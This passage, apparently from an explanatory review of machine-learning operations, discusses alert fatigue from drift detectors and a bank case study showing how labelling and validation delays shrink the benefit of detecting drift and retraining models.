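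These accounts are good evidence that some engineers ignore or silence alerts. Meta's abandoned monitor is another example, and Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues cite a case study at a different company where most engineering teams ignored data-validation alerts. It is plausible that false alarms also make engineers miss real failures, but these studies did not measure that effect. Testing it would require records of real failures and of the response to each alert, at different false-alarm rates. Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision when failures are rare, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed.

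Equally little evidence supports the claim that better detectors relieve the problem. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues state that GATE reduced alert fatigue during engineers' shifts, but they give no figures for the number of alerts, response times or missed failures before and after its introduction. The wider literature has the same gap. Naveed and colleagues found interview studies with 126 participants in total and surveys with 720 that document what practitioners find difficult, but only two of the sources that presented a method or tool tested it with users. Han and Qu measured the harm done by unnecessary alarms, but in a system that responded to every alarm automatically.

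### From an alarm to a new model

A correct alarm helps users only once someone repairs the model. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied this delay with the bank BGL BNP Paribas. The bank's model decides whether to accept or refuse a client's transaction. The correct label typically takes 10 days to arrive, and checking a new model before use takes another 28, so in the simulations a new model was ready 38 days after an alarm. At the bank's average of about 530 transactions a day, the old model would process roughly 20,000 transactions in that time.

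The researchers built a model similar to the bank's and replayed 1.09 million transactions from a 5.6-year period. They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. The best detector scored 0.5909 if a new model was available immediately and 0.5871 with the bank's delays. The researchers estimated that 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the difference of 0.0038 corresponds to about 1,100.

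The difference is small on the full scale but large compared with the benefit of retraining. According to the abstract, ignoring delays leads to overestimating this benefit by up to 39.86%. The two scores would match this figure if a model that was never retrained scored about 0.578.

Delays also changed which detector scored highest, from Page–Hinkley to a version of HDDM. With 32 retrained models, that version was more accurate than any fixed schedule, including one that used 136. This substantially reduces the work for a bank that must check every new model by hand. However, a fixed schedule, which needs no detector, was better if the bank could check no more than seven new models.

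With a delay this long, a faster detector helps only modestly. If detection takes 10 days and replacing the model takes another 38, halving the detection time shortens the total from 48 days to 43. Halving the 28 days of checks would save 14 days. On a public dataset of electricity prices, no detector or retraining schedule did better than keeping the original model when the lag was 38 days. With a 10-day lag, detectors that monitor errors became worthwhile, but only for an operator willing to retrain at least 12 times.

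The engineers interviewed by Shankar, Garcia and colleagues often avoided the wait by leaving the model as it was. Several kept an older or simpler model ready as a replacement. Others added rules to correct particular mistakes. One model failed to recognise the Egyptian president's name because of its many spellings. Relabelling the training data would have taken too much work, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Such rules restore service quickly, but they accumulate. One engineer said that removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might fail.
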